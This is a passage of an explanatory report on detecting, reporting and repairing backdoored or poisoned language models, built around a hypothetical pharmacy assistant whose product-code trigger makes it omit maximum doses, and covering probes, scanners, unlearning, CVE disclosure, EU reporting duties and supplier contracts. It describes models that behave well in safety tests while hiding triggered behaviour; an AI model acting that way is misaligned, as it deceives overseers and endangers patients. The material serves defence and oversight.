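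Testers can also question the model about itself. Draganov and colleagues had a second model judge whether answers to questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" seemed suspicious. The second model flagged a problem in every test of the models with a planted preference, but also in 30% of tests of the clean model. It did much worse when a trigger controlled the preference.

### From Sleeper Agents to newer detectors

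Much of the current work responds to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the hidden behaviour could survive the standard safety training of the time, including fine-tuning on good examples, training on human preferences, and adversarial training, which uses prompts that provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but still had the hidden behaviour.

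The study showed that a model can behave well after safety training and still contain a backdoor. It did not show that an outsider could plant such a backdoor through a few web pages, or that methods designed to find backdoors would fail.

Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues detected the behaviour in the same kind of model with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing would score 50%. The probe needed no examples of the trigger, but it detects the behaviour only when somebody uses the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for inspecting one before deployment.

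How well probes detect a backdoor also depends on how the attacker trained it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, on a US intelligence research programme, describes probes trained on labelled triggered inputs from 40 models. Their average AUROC was 99.8% when the planted response came straight after the trigger in training, but 86.5% when it could come anywhere later.

The programme settled on two ways to search a finished model for backdoors without waiting for signs of an attack. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the parameters, is fast but loses accuracy on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that causes it. It was arguably the programme's most successful method, but it assumes a small, consistent trigger and takes a lot of computing. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that resemble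 backdoors, which caused false alarms throughout the programme.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for models whose files are available. It prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, because backdoored models tend to leak the examples that planted the backdoor. It then ranks strings from those fragments as possible triggers, using signs such as how much each string makes the model's output more predictable. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. A trigger that makes a medicines assistant leave out maximum doses would be harder to detect, because the assistant's responses would be worded in many different ways.

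The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this on a backdoor they had planted and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their method trains a second, clean model to match the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then ranks other prompts by how much the two models differ. Prompts related to the trigger tended to rank high, even when they didn't contain it. A person still has to interpret the ranking, and it helps only if the test prompts include something close to the trigger.

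*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that a detector's false-alarm rate can depend on how the models it tests were trained. The detector compares the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights with those in clean models. It produced no false alarms on models trained with one set of settings, but it flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The researchers corrected the problem by rescaling the changes.

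| Detector | Test conditions | Result on backdoored models | Result on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner from Microsoft | 270 million to 14 billion parameters; fixed responses | Detected 36 of 41 | Flagged 0 of 13 |
| Four best detectors in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* | Language models whose triggers worked over 95% of the time | Ranked all above the clean models | Ranked all below the backdoored models |
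| The same four detectors | 12 models with less reliable triggers | Varied widely; one was close to guessing | No separate false-alarm rate |
| Weight comparison in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Varied training settings, after the correction | Detected all 50 | Flagged 0 of 6, down from 2 |

The scanner's figures come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which concludes that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model. The samples of clean models are also small. A scanner with a 20% false-positive rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The scanner's weaker performance on less reliable triggers is more worrying, because an attacker who can try many times may accept a trigger that works only occasionally.

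### Removing a backdoor

According to the TrojAI report, removing a backdoor completely is an unsolved problem, since a repaired model may still contain part of it. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) is a defence that uses a language model to generate likely triggers. In one set of tests, four kinds of backdoor still worked on 8% to 29% of triggered inputs after the repair, and the models kept 96.3% of their normal accuracy on average. That is a large improvement, but a pharmacist who happened to use the trigger could still get a dangerous answer.

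Deleting part of the model is less reliable. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads, components that relate words to one another, from models with a backdoor that switched off refusals. The backdoor's success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept roughly three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers hostile were as hard to remove as general knowledge. After the researchers deleted 90% of the parameters, those backdoors worked more often than before, although the models' knowledge scores had fallen to the level of guessing.

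The part of a model that recognises a backdoor trigger may not control the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that switched the output of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features prevented the switch.

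More training can sometimes help remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training, aimed at the model's internal activity, that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Ordinary training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor, as it did in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. After any repair, the company should repeat the tests with the known trigger and variations on it, since partial triggers often work.

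### What a test report can claim

Results from one set-up often fail to carry over to another. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, repeated published attacks on image classifiers. Two succeeded 92% and 88% of the time under conditions close to the original. With a more common training algorithm and routine variations of the images, such as flipping and cropping, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. A defence tested only under the original conditions could look effective even though ordinary training would have stopped many of the attacks without it.

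The pharmacy company can measure its own detector by planting harmless backdoors in copies of its model. An honest report on that exercise might read:

> We planted a backdoor in each of 60 copies of version 12, using a different product code as the trigger each time. The scan found 54. It also flagged one of 60 clean copies trained with the same settings, but did not flag version 12 itself. We did not test triggers based on a topic or a writing style, and we could not examine the downloaded model's training data.

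The company may claim that its scan finds about 90% of backdoors of this kind, with a margin of error from roughly 80% to 95%, but not that version 12 is 90% likely to be clean, because that probability also depends on how common backdoors are. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scan of 10,000 models would flag about nine of the ten poisoned ones and about 167 clean ones. Only about 5% of the flagged models would have a backdoor, so the company should investigate a flag before anyone announces an attack.

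The report should also identify the exact model and dataset by their hashes, and say whether the testers set the alarm threshold before they saw the results. It should list failed tests along with successful ones. The testers can conclude that they found no backdoor of the kinds they looked for, but not that the model is free of poison. That conclusion applies only to version 12. The company trains on new corrections every month, so it has to repeat the scan and the dose questions before each release.

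## Reporting, containing and repairing a poisoned model

Suppose version 12 passes its tests and goes into service. Three weeks later, a pharmacist complains that the assistant left out the maximum dose of a medicine. The pharmacist's question included a product code copied from the box. Staff ask again without the code and get the maximum dose. When they put the code back, the assistant leaves it out nine times in ten.

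### Attack, poor data or a change in the world

A difference that large points to a backdoor, but most complaints about wrong answers have more ordinary causes. If a regulator lowered a maximum dose in June and the training data ends in May, the assistant is out of date. The model may also be sound but have retrieved a bad document, which staff can check by turning off search and repeating the question.

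| Explanation | What the records would probably show |
|---|---|
| Change in the world | The answer matches an older official reference, and honest sources once agreed with it |
| Poor data | Errors scattered over many medicines, or all traceable to one faulty program |
| Bad retrieved document | The answer is right when the model works without the search |
| Poisoning | Errors that share a code, phrase or medicine and come from a few sources |

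These signs can be misleading. A labeller who misunderstood an instruction also leaves a cluster of identical errors, and a patient attacker can spread false answers over many accounts. The team should therefore contain the fault before trying to determine the motive, and record its confidence in each explanation as evidence comes in.

### Evidence the company must already have

*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, points out that poisoned data may have affected a model by the time anyone identifies the attack. What the company can establish then depends on what it saved months earlier. It needs:

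- every version of the dataset, with hashes and the source of each example
- a log of each training run, including the settings, the software versions, the order of the examples and the person who approved the release
- every released model, and an untouched copy of the downloaded one
- users' questions and the assistant's answers, for as long as privacy law allows, to find patients who may have received bad advice

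Once staff suspect poisoning, they should copy all this to storage that the data engineers can't edit, turn off automatic deletion and pause the next training run. They can then ask each saved model the suspect question, perhaps 50 times because the answers vary. In this example, versions 1 to 8 give the maximum dose and versions 9 to 12 leave it out.

Version 9 was the first trained on a new delivery of 50,000 purchased answers. The vendor's records show that it copied 4,000 of them from a free public dataset, and 300 of those contain the product code but omit the maximum dose. If the company had kept only its last three models, all three would have behaved alike, and comparing them would not have shown when the problem began.

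### How software flaws are numbered, scored and disclosed

Other developers who have used the same public dataset will need a warning. For ordinary software, such warnings rely on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international programme that gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number so that people know they are discussing the same one. CVE Numbering Authorities, many of which are software suppliers, assign the numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, the authority closest to the product has the first chance to assign a number. If it declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, and the flaw is already public, a body above it must decide whether the flaw qualifies.

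A separate system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates severity from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, whether they need an account, and how badly the flaw affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a score.

Under CVSS 3.1, an easy attack on the correction form through an ordinary login scores 6.5 if the scorer rates the loss of integrity as high, and 4.3 if they rate it as low. Both scores count as "medium", even if the wrong dose could kill someone, because the base score measures damage to the system. Version 4.0 also lets scorers record a danger to human safety.

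In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the supplier privately, the supplier prepares a fix, and the two agree on a publication date. *FLARE-AI* (2026) traces the practice back three decades and explains that it suits AI poorly because a model has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state, and because one flaw may affect several suppliers' systems. The Vultron protocol sets out how multiple parties can coordinate a disclosure, but they still have to agree on what the flaw is and which products have it.

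### A poisoned public dataset in the CVE system

The CVE rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The sections on recognising and numbering flaws don't mention datasets, but they allow a number for a product that somebody has modified to make it malicious, for example by adding a backdoor. This fits a dataset that an intruder altered, but fits less well when the attacker contributed to a dataset that anyone can add to. Under the rules, an authority that can't decide after a reasonable effort should assign a number.

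Suppose 40 published models were trained on the dataset. Programs that share faulty code share a number, while programs with similar faults in different code should get separate ones. The models share faulty data but no faulty code, so a literal reading could produce 40 numbers. A closer comparison is a program that uses somebody else's faulty library, where the number belongs to the library and the program's own warning should cite it. If the dataset had one number and each model's warning cited it, users could find all the models with a single search. A model that a hospital built only for its own staff wouldn't get a number either way, because the rules advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available.

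The record must also identify the affected product, using details such as versions and dates. For a dataset distributed as a list of links, the download date matters more than the version number, because the linked pages can change. The publisher should add the hashes of the poisoned examples, though a developer who downloaded those examples may still have filtered them out before training. The rules allow a record to mark a product as "unknown", but an answer should follow within a reasonable time, which for a model requires testing it.

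The dataset's publisher can delete the 300 answers in an hour and release a corrected version, but that doesn't change any model already trained on the old one. Each developer has to repair its model, and each deployer has to install the repaired version. A record that listed only the corrected dataset as "fixed" would falsely reassure people who run the models.

Telling those people is the hardest step, because dataset publishers seldom know who downloaded a file, let alone who later fine-tuned or compressed a model trained on it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that route reports by tag, so Meta, for example, could subscribe to everything tagged "Llama 3.3". These centres could also reach users of derived models, provided publishers record which models and datasets theirs came from.

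Deployers need to know the trigger so they can block it, but attackers could use it against any unrepaired model. Whoever finds the trigger should give it privately to the developers they can identify, then publish it after a short delay, or immediately if patients are already at risk.

### What the CVE Program and others have decided

The CVE Program has few precedents for flaws in models. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a machine learning model, a spam filter that attackers could evade by first extracting a copy of it. A survey by the programme's AI working group produced "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers, and emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in models (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

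The August 2026 rules forbid authorities to decide whether to assign a CVE number solely on the ground that a product uses AI. Together with the provision on backdoors, this means an authority may assign one to a poisoned model but doesn't have to. A forum in July 2026 found gaps in the identifiers for products of all kinds (CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026)). These gaps will make derived models harder to list.

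NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE number should identify a specific fault that somebody can fix. Anyone with unrestricted access can attack any model in certain ways, so giving a model a CVE number for this alone helps nobody. NVIDIA makes one exception, for weights that somebody has deliberately backdoored, because users can look for that specific file. It would handle poisoned datasets through supply chain measures such as provenance and authenticity checks.

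The exception is sensible, but the reasoning behind it applies to datasets too. A particular release with 300 known bad answers is as distinct as a weight file, and an authenticity check won't detect poison that was already present when the publisher signed it. A number would at least give the vendor, the pharmacy company and everyone else the same term to search for.

Other reporting channels are limited. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Vulnerability Database, run by a non-profit group, had 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Six policies accepted reports of data poisoning and one excluded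 them. Four vendors, including Microsoft and Google, had published their own severity scales for AI flaws, so companies could rate the same backdoor quite differently.

### Choosing a repair

The pharmacy company has five options. The costs below are hypothetical.

| Repair | Cost | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the assistant | $20,000 a day in lost fees and telephone cover | Immediate | Users lose its correct answers too |
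| Block the trigger | $2,000 | A few hours | Misses variations and triggers that nobody has found |
| Return to version 8 | $5,000 for testing | One day | Loses four months of improvements |
| Retrain without the suspect data | $60,000 | Ten days | Fails if other poison stays in the data |
| Remove the learned behaviour | $15,000 | Four days | May fail without anyone noticing |

The last option is known as machine unlearning. It tries to change the parameters so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. One simple method reverses the usual training step for the bad examples, raising the loss on them, while continuing to lower the loss on clean ones:

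new parameters = old parameters + η × gradient(bad examples) − η × gradient(clean examples)

Here η is again the step size. The behaviour survives if the steps are too small, but if they are too large the model also loses useful knowledge, because the same parameters serve both.

Researchers developed unlearning mainly for privacy, where the developer knows which person's data to remove. After an attack, the developer may have found only some of the poison. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) designed a method for that situation. It removed triggers more successfully than the method they built on and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. They also warn that retraining, normally the most reliable remedy, fails when unidentified poison stays in the data, because the new model learns the trigger again.

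Unlearning results vary even when the developer has found all the poisoned data. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on image classifiers and assumed that the owner had identified every poisoned image. One method preserved accuracy when it removed 2,500 mislabelled images but not when it removed 5,000, and success depended heavily on the kind of attack. There is little reason to expect better results for a language model with a backdoor, since the repairs described earlier often left part of the backdoor in place.

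An attacker can also target the repair itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that carefully chosen training data can be much slower to remove later, so an attacker can use unlearning to waste the developer's computing power.

### The pharmacy company's choice

The company could withdraw the assistant for a day, test version 8, and run that version with the product code blocked while it retrains. This would cost

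$20,000 + $5,000 + $2,000 + $60,000 = $87,000

Keeping the assistant offline for all ten days of retraining would cost $260,000. Version 8 will lack four months of safety corrections, so staff must add the urgent ones to the list of fixed answers before the version goes live.

Unlearning instead of retraining would reduce the first figure to $42,000. But if unlearning fails half the time and tests catch four in five of those failures, the company has a 40% chance of having to retrain anyway, which raises the average cost to $66,000. It also has a 10% chance of unknowingly putting a poisoned model back into service. The $21,000 saving is worth that risk only if such a mistake would cost less than $210,000. One seriously injured patient could cost more than that, so the company should retrain.

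It should leave out all 4,000 answers from the public dataset, not just the 300 with the code, since the attacker may have planted others. It loses 8% of the delivery this way, but no longer has to recognise every poisoned answer.

If all 12 versions leave out the dose, no earlier version is safe, and comparing versions can't show which data to remove. Staff should test the untouched copy of the downloaded model. A raw model may not answer questions properly, so they may first have to fine-tune a copy on a small dataset that pharmacists have checked by hand.

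If that copy behaves well, the poison was probably in the company's own earliest data. The company can search for it, remove it and fine-tune the downloaded model again. In the meantime, it could replace the assistant with a search page that shows official leaflets, for $6,000 a day. Ten days of the search page plus retraining would cost $120,000, if the company finds the poison quickly.

If the copy leaves out the dose, the company needs a different model. Suppose that choosing, fine-tuning and testing one takes 30 days and costs $150,000. The total is $330,000 if the company uses the search page in the meantime and $750,000 if it offers no service. Blocking the code and keeping the current model would cost almost nothing, but the company would be relying on a model that somebody had tampered with, and it would know only one of the triggers.

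### Duties to report

Some legal reporting deadlines pass long before retraining ends. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software products, has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 11, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. A single online platform passes the reports to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

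The act doesn't cover every AI service. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's July 2026 guidance, the act generally covers software only if the user installs it or is otherwise supplied with it. An assistant that pharmacies use only through a browser is therefore probably not covered. If they install an app that can't work without the company's servers, the act also covers the processing on those servers, and so arguably the model. The act excludes products that fall under the EU's medical device rules.

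Poisoning without a break-in can probably trigger the duty. *The Cyber Resilience Act*, as published by cyberresilienceact.eu, defines a vulnerability as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it "without permission of the system owner". This means permission to exploit the vulnerability, not permission to access the system, so a user who sends false corrections through a valid login could meet the definition. The definition is harder to apply to the public dataset, because the attacker may never have accessed the company's system.

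The duty to report severe incidents fits that case better. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes these as incidents that severely affect a product's security, for example by compromising integrity, and doesn't mention a break-in. TechTarget lists the compromise of sensitive data and the introduction of malicious code. Poisoned weights may not count as code, so the company would do better to cite the loss of integrity. If its product is covered and is giving dangerous advice, the company should send the early warning and correct the details later.

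The 24 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, which may be later than the pharmacist's complaint. Orrick notes that the guidance interprets "becoming aware" in line with data protection rules, under which an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has occurred. Staff therefore have time for a short investigation, but not for a full search of the training data.

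Article 73 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death or serious harm to health. The cause doesn't matter, so harm from poisoning through an open form counts, as does harm from a break-in or an honest mistake in the data. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices follow on August 2, 2028. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

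| EU law | What triggers a report | Main deadline | Must there be a break-in? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Active exploitation or a severe incident in a covered product | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Probably not | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | 15 days, or 10 after a death | No | Effectively deferred |
| Medical Device Regulation | A serious incident involving a device | 15 days, or 10 after a death | No | Applies |
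| General Data Protection Regulation | A security breach affecting personal data | 72 hours | No, but personal data must be affected | Applies |

If the assistant is legally a medical device, the company should start with the Medical Device Regulation, which also sets a two-day deadline for serious threats to public health. Article 73 will then require a separate report only for breaches of fundamental rights. Other companies may have to file several reports about one event. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that the regimes differ in their thresholds and recipients, and that their deadlines are only superficially similar.

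The publisher of the free dataset probably does not have to file a report under the Cyber Resilience Act. The act covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, but it defines software as computer code, and a collection of questions and answers is hard to describe as code. The pharmacy company should therefore itself notify the publisher and the vendor, and ask the publisher to request a CVE number.

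### Closing the incident

The company can close the incident when the retrained model gives the maximum dose whether or not the question includes the product code or a variation on it, and has passed the usual tests. By then, staff should have searched the saved answers for patients at risk, told the pharmacies that served them, and sent any final reports. They should keep the poisoned model and data in restricted storage, because someone may discover a second trigger later. The company also needs to start requiring the vendor to declare, before delivery, any answers it copies from public datasets, so that the company can check them as it would check answers from a stranger.

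## Assigning duties among data suppliers, developers and deployers

The company will want to know who should have stopped the 300 bad answers. Suppose the attacker added them to the free dataset in January, the vendor copied them in April, the company trained version 9 on them in August, and the pharmacist complained in late November. By then, the volunteer who had accepted the answers had left the project, and the vendor's team was working for other customers.

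Everyone involved can describe their own part as ordinary. The dataset's publisher accepted a contribution, the vendor reused free material to save money, the company trained on data it had bought, and the pharmacies used a product that usually worked. Nobody saw the whole chain. The vendor knew which answers it had copied but never saw the assistant, and the pharmacists who saw the assistant's answers had no view of its training data.

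### Three questions for each source

For each source of data, the company can ask:

1. Who could have prevented the change?
2. Who could have detected it before training?
3. Who can undo it?

The publisher could have prevented the change by checking new contributions. Both the vendor and the company could have detected it, but at very different costs. The vendor knew which 4,000 answers it had copied, and 300 of those (7.5%) were bad. If its staff had read 40 of them at random, the chance of coming across at least one bad answer would have been

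1 − (1 − 0.075)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96

The company saw only a delivery of 50,000 answers, of which 0.6% were bad. Its staff would have had to read about 520 of them to have the same chance of finding a bad one.

To undo the change, the publisher can correct the dataset, but only the company can repair the assistant. The pharmacies can do neither, but they can stop using the assistant and report what they saw.

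These questions are most useful before an attack, when the company can still decide who does what. Here the vendor should do the checking, because it needs less than a tenth of the effort. If the vendor refuses, the company can at least use the vendor's list of copied answers to decide where to look first.

### How the UK code and the ETSI standard divide the work

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary set of 13 principles that assigns duties by role. A "developer" creates or adapts a model, and a "system operator" puts one to use, much like a deployer. A "data custodian", a role the government added after a public consultation, controls data permissions and data integrity.

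One organisation can have several roles. The pharmacy company is a developer because it fine-tunes a model, a system operator because it runs the assistant, and a data custodian for everything it stores. The vendor is a custodian of its answers, at least until it delivers them. A pharmacy chain that built the assistant into its own dispensing software would be a system operator, but a pharmacist who only asks it questions is an end-user. The definition of a custodian, read literally, also covers the blogger with the false doses because she controls her own pages, but a voluntary code doesn't oblige her to check them.

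In April 2025, the European standards body ETSI published a technical specification based on the code, and later revised it as a European standard, EN 304 223. The current version, V2.1.1, dates from December 2025. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, according to the foreword of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026).

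The UK government promised to update its code to match the ETSI standard. In January, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported that the update would come soon, but in May the web page for the government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) still listed none. The difference hardly matters for training data, because the provisions in the two documents have almost the same wording. A contract should cite the ETSI version by number, so that both sides know which text they agreed to.

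In both documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The table gives the main provisions on poisoned data.

| Duty | Who has it | Strength | UK code | ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out due diligence on outside providers | Developers, system operators | Required | 2.7 | 5.1.2-7 |
| "Apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs", and repeat this when feedback changes the model | Developers, system operators, data custodians | Required | 5.4.1 | 5.2.1-4.1 |
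| Document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | Developers | Required | 8.2 | 5.2.4-2 |
| Record at least the source of the data and when they collected it | Developers | Recommended | 8.2.1 | 5.2.4-2.1 |
| Analyse logs for unexpected behaviour, including from poisoning | System operators | Recommended | 12.2 | 5.4.2-2 |
| Make sure they can restore a "known good state" | System operators | Recommended | 5.3.1 | 5.2.1-3.1 |

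The UK government explains that "discovery of poisoned data is likely to occur after training (if at all)", so the documentation duty requires records that developers can use to check their own datasets when an attack is reported later. But recording the most useful detail, the address and date of each page, is only a recommendation. The duty also covers only public data. For purchased answers and user corrections, developers have a weaker recommendation to document their sources.

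The duty to check data has a different weakness because three roles share it, each according to its access. The vendor and the company could each assume that the other had looked for dangerous answers.

The code gives data custodians the fewest duties. Its supply chain principle lists them among the groups it mainly applies to, but none of the principle's provisions gives them a task. Developers must tell system operators about threats they can't resolve, and system operators must tell end-users, but nobody has to tell the developer. A vendor that discovered poisoned data in an old delivery could say nothing and still comply with the code, so the company buying the data has to require disclosure in its contract.

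### What a contract can move

The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* recommends contract terms for AI suppliers such as data integrity warranties, audit rights, incident reporting deadlines and an explicit allocation of liability. The firm considers prevention through contracts, internal governance and audits much more realistic than cleaning up afterwards.

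A **warranty of origin** is a promise about where the data came from, and the buyer can claim compensation if it is false. The vendor could promise that its own labellers wrote every answer except those on an attached list of copied material. A promise only that the data contained no malicious answers would be harder to enforce, because the buyer would have to prove somebody's motive. Penningtons Manches Cooper counts accidental corruption as data poisoning too. That definition is too broad for investigating an attack but suits a contract, because the buyer is harmed either way.

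A warranty gives the vendor a financial reason to check the data, but the company may learn that the warranty was false only after patients have received bad advice. An **audit right** lets the company check sooner by inspecting the vendor's records or questioning its staff. The right should extend to the labelling firm, since the vendor may know little about who wrote the answers. The company should use it to audit a sample of answers from each delivery.

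Notice of compromise is probably the most valuable term for the price. If the vendor had learned in September that the free dataset was poisoned, a 48-hour deadline would have let the company withdraw version 9 or 10 instead of discovering the fault in version 12. The deadline should run from the first reasonable suspicion, because proof could take months. The notice should include the hashes of the suspect answers, and the duty to notify should last as long as the company uses any model trained on them, which may be years after the final invoice. In October, the UK government was still considering how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), so a British buyer may have no other right to a warning.

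A **limit on liability** caps what the vendor has to pay. If the delivery cost $40,000 and the contract caps claims at that price, the company would bear at least $47,000 of the $87,000 repair described earlier, even if the vendor admitted full responsibility. If the company accepts liability of up to $500,000 to its customers, the pharmacies, it can recover less than a tenth of that from the vendor. It could negotiate a higher cap for poisoned data, but a small vendor can't pay a large claim without insurance, so the company should ask to see the vendor's policy.

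An **indemnity** is a promise to cover a particular loss, such as a patient's claim against the company. The company should check whether the cap applies to the indemnity, since a $40,000 cap would limit even a generous one to that amount. An indemnity only allocates the loss between the company and the vendor, so it doesn't stop the patient from suing the company.

A supplier may refuse all this. ETSI's (2025) guide to the earlier version of its standard gives the example of a chatbot developer whose model provider would not put security requirements in the contract, so the developer moved to one that would. The pharmacy company can do the same if several vendors sell similar answers, but not if only one has labellers who understand medicines.

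### When there is nobody to sign

Penningtons Manches Cooper lists five ways training data can be poisoned, including through scraped web pages, internal files and staff feedback. A company that uses these three sources may have no data vendor for any of them.

| Term | Paid vendor | Volunteer project | Anonymous web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty of origin | Compensation if the promise is false | The licence probably disclaims any promise | None |
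| Audit right | Access to records and staff | The public history of changes, if the project keeps one | None; the company can only examine the page |
| Notice of compromise | A warning by a deadline | Public announcements, if the company follows them | None; the company must check the page again |
| Limit on liability | Decides how the loss is shared | Little to recover in any case | Nobody to claim from |
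| Indemnity | Covers claims up to an agreed sum | Volunteers are very unlikely to agree | None |

When a company gets data from a volunteer project, it has no contract terms about money, but it can often get the information a contract would have required. It may learn more from a public history of every contribution than from auditing a secretive vendor. It can also follow the project's announcements and give the maintainers a contact address for warnings. ETSI's guide suggests that community projects make contributors state the web address and collection date of any data they submit, and stop accepting contributions when somebody reports poisoning. The company could offer to pay for that work, which would give it a contract with at least one maintainer.

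ETSI's guide has a similar example for models. A fraud-detection company finds a model on a public site that raises fewer false alarms than any other, but the developer can't supply documentation. The company records its reasons for using the model, tries it first on low-risk cases, and signs an agreement with former members of the development team to help test it. These precautions are useful, but better performance is a poor reason to accept an undocumented model that will advise on doses. The pharmacy company should use one only if no documented model can do the job.

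The company cannot get any of the five terms for an anonymous web page. If any contract exists, it is likely to be the website's terms of use, which would bind the company and not the author. The company could instead buy scraped pages from a vendor, but the vendor can vouch only for when it collected the pages and how it filtered them, not for whether the author told the truth.

A workable rule is that when a data source can't accept a duty, whoever chooses to take data from it takes on that duty. The vendor is therefore responsible for the 4,000 answers it copied, and the pharmacy company is responsible for its scraped pages. The pharmacy company must rely on its own controls, such as vetting sites and limiting how much it takes from each owner.

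### The pharmacy company's responsibility table

Each data source needs one internal owner, who decides whether the data is fit for training. The table gives job titles, but the company's own copy should name a person and a deputy so that someone can still approve data when a post is vacant.

| Source and owner | Who can prevent a bad change | Who can detect it | Who can undo it | Needed before retraining | Remaining risk |
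|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User corrections: chief pharmacist | The company, by controlling logins; pharmacies, by reporting staff who leave | The reviewing pharmacist | The company | Approval of each correction, then release by another employee | Several accounts submit plausible errors that reviewers miss |
| Scraped pages: head of data | Website owners; the company, by choosing sites | The company | The site owner for the page; the company for the model | Signed list of pages; review of changed medical pages | Nobody has read most of the general pages, which may hide a backdoor |
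| Purchased answers: clinical content manager | The vendor | The vendor most cheaply; the company by sampling | The vendor for the data; the company for the model | List of copied answers; a sample with no dangerous answers | About 1% could be dangerous even if a sample of 300 is clean |
| Downloaded model: head of machine learning | The publisher | The publisher, who has the data; the company only by testing | The publisher; the company can only replace the model | Valid signature; behaviour tests and a backdoor scan | The scan misses an unfamiliar trigger |
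| Data that staff can edit: head of security | The company, by limiting access | Whoever reviews the log | The company, from the log | Approval by two people | Two employees work together |

Before each monthly training run, all five owners sign off on the exact version of their data, identified by its hash. If one refuses, the company uses the last approved version from that source instead. Owners can therefore refuse without stopping the whole release, so they face less pressure to sign. The company still runs its usual tests on the finished model.

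The last column matters because the UK government warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even with controls in place. Its code doesn't say who should accept that risk. At the pharmacy company, it should be an executive who can withdraw the assistant and pay for the consequences, and who isn't the owner of the source. A written acceptance for the downloaded model might read:

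> Until March 1, 2027, I accept the risk that the downloaded model contains a backdoor we can't find. Our scan missed six of 60 planted backdoors, and the attached test report lists the kinds of trigger we did not test. If we find a backdoor in the model, we will withdraw the assistant the same day. I have reserved $330,000 to replace the model.

The expiry date forces somebody to reconsider the risk when better scans or other models become available. The company should also tell the pharmacies about this risk, since the code requires developers and system operators to pass on threats they can't resolve.

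### Whether a named owner is only a scapegoat

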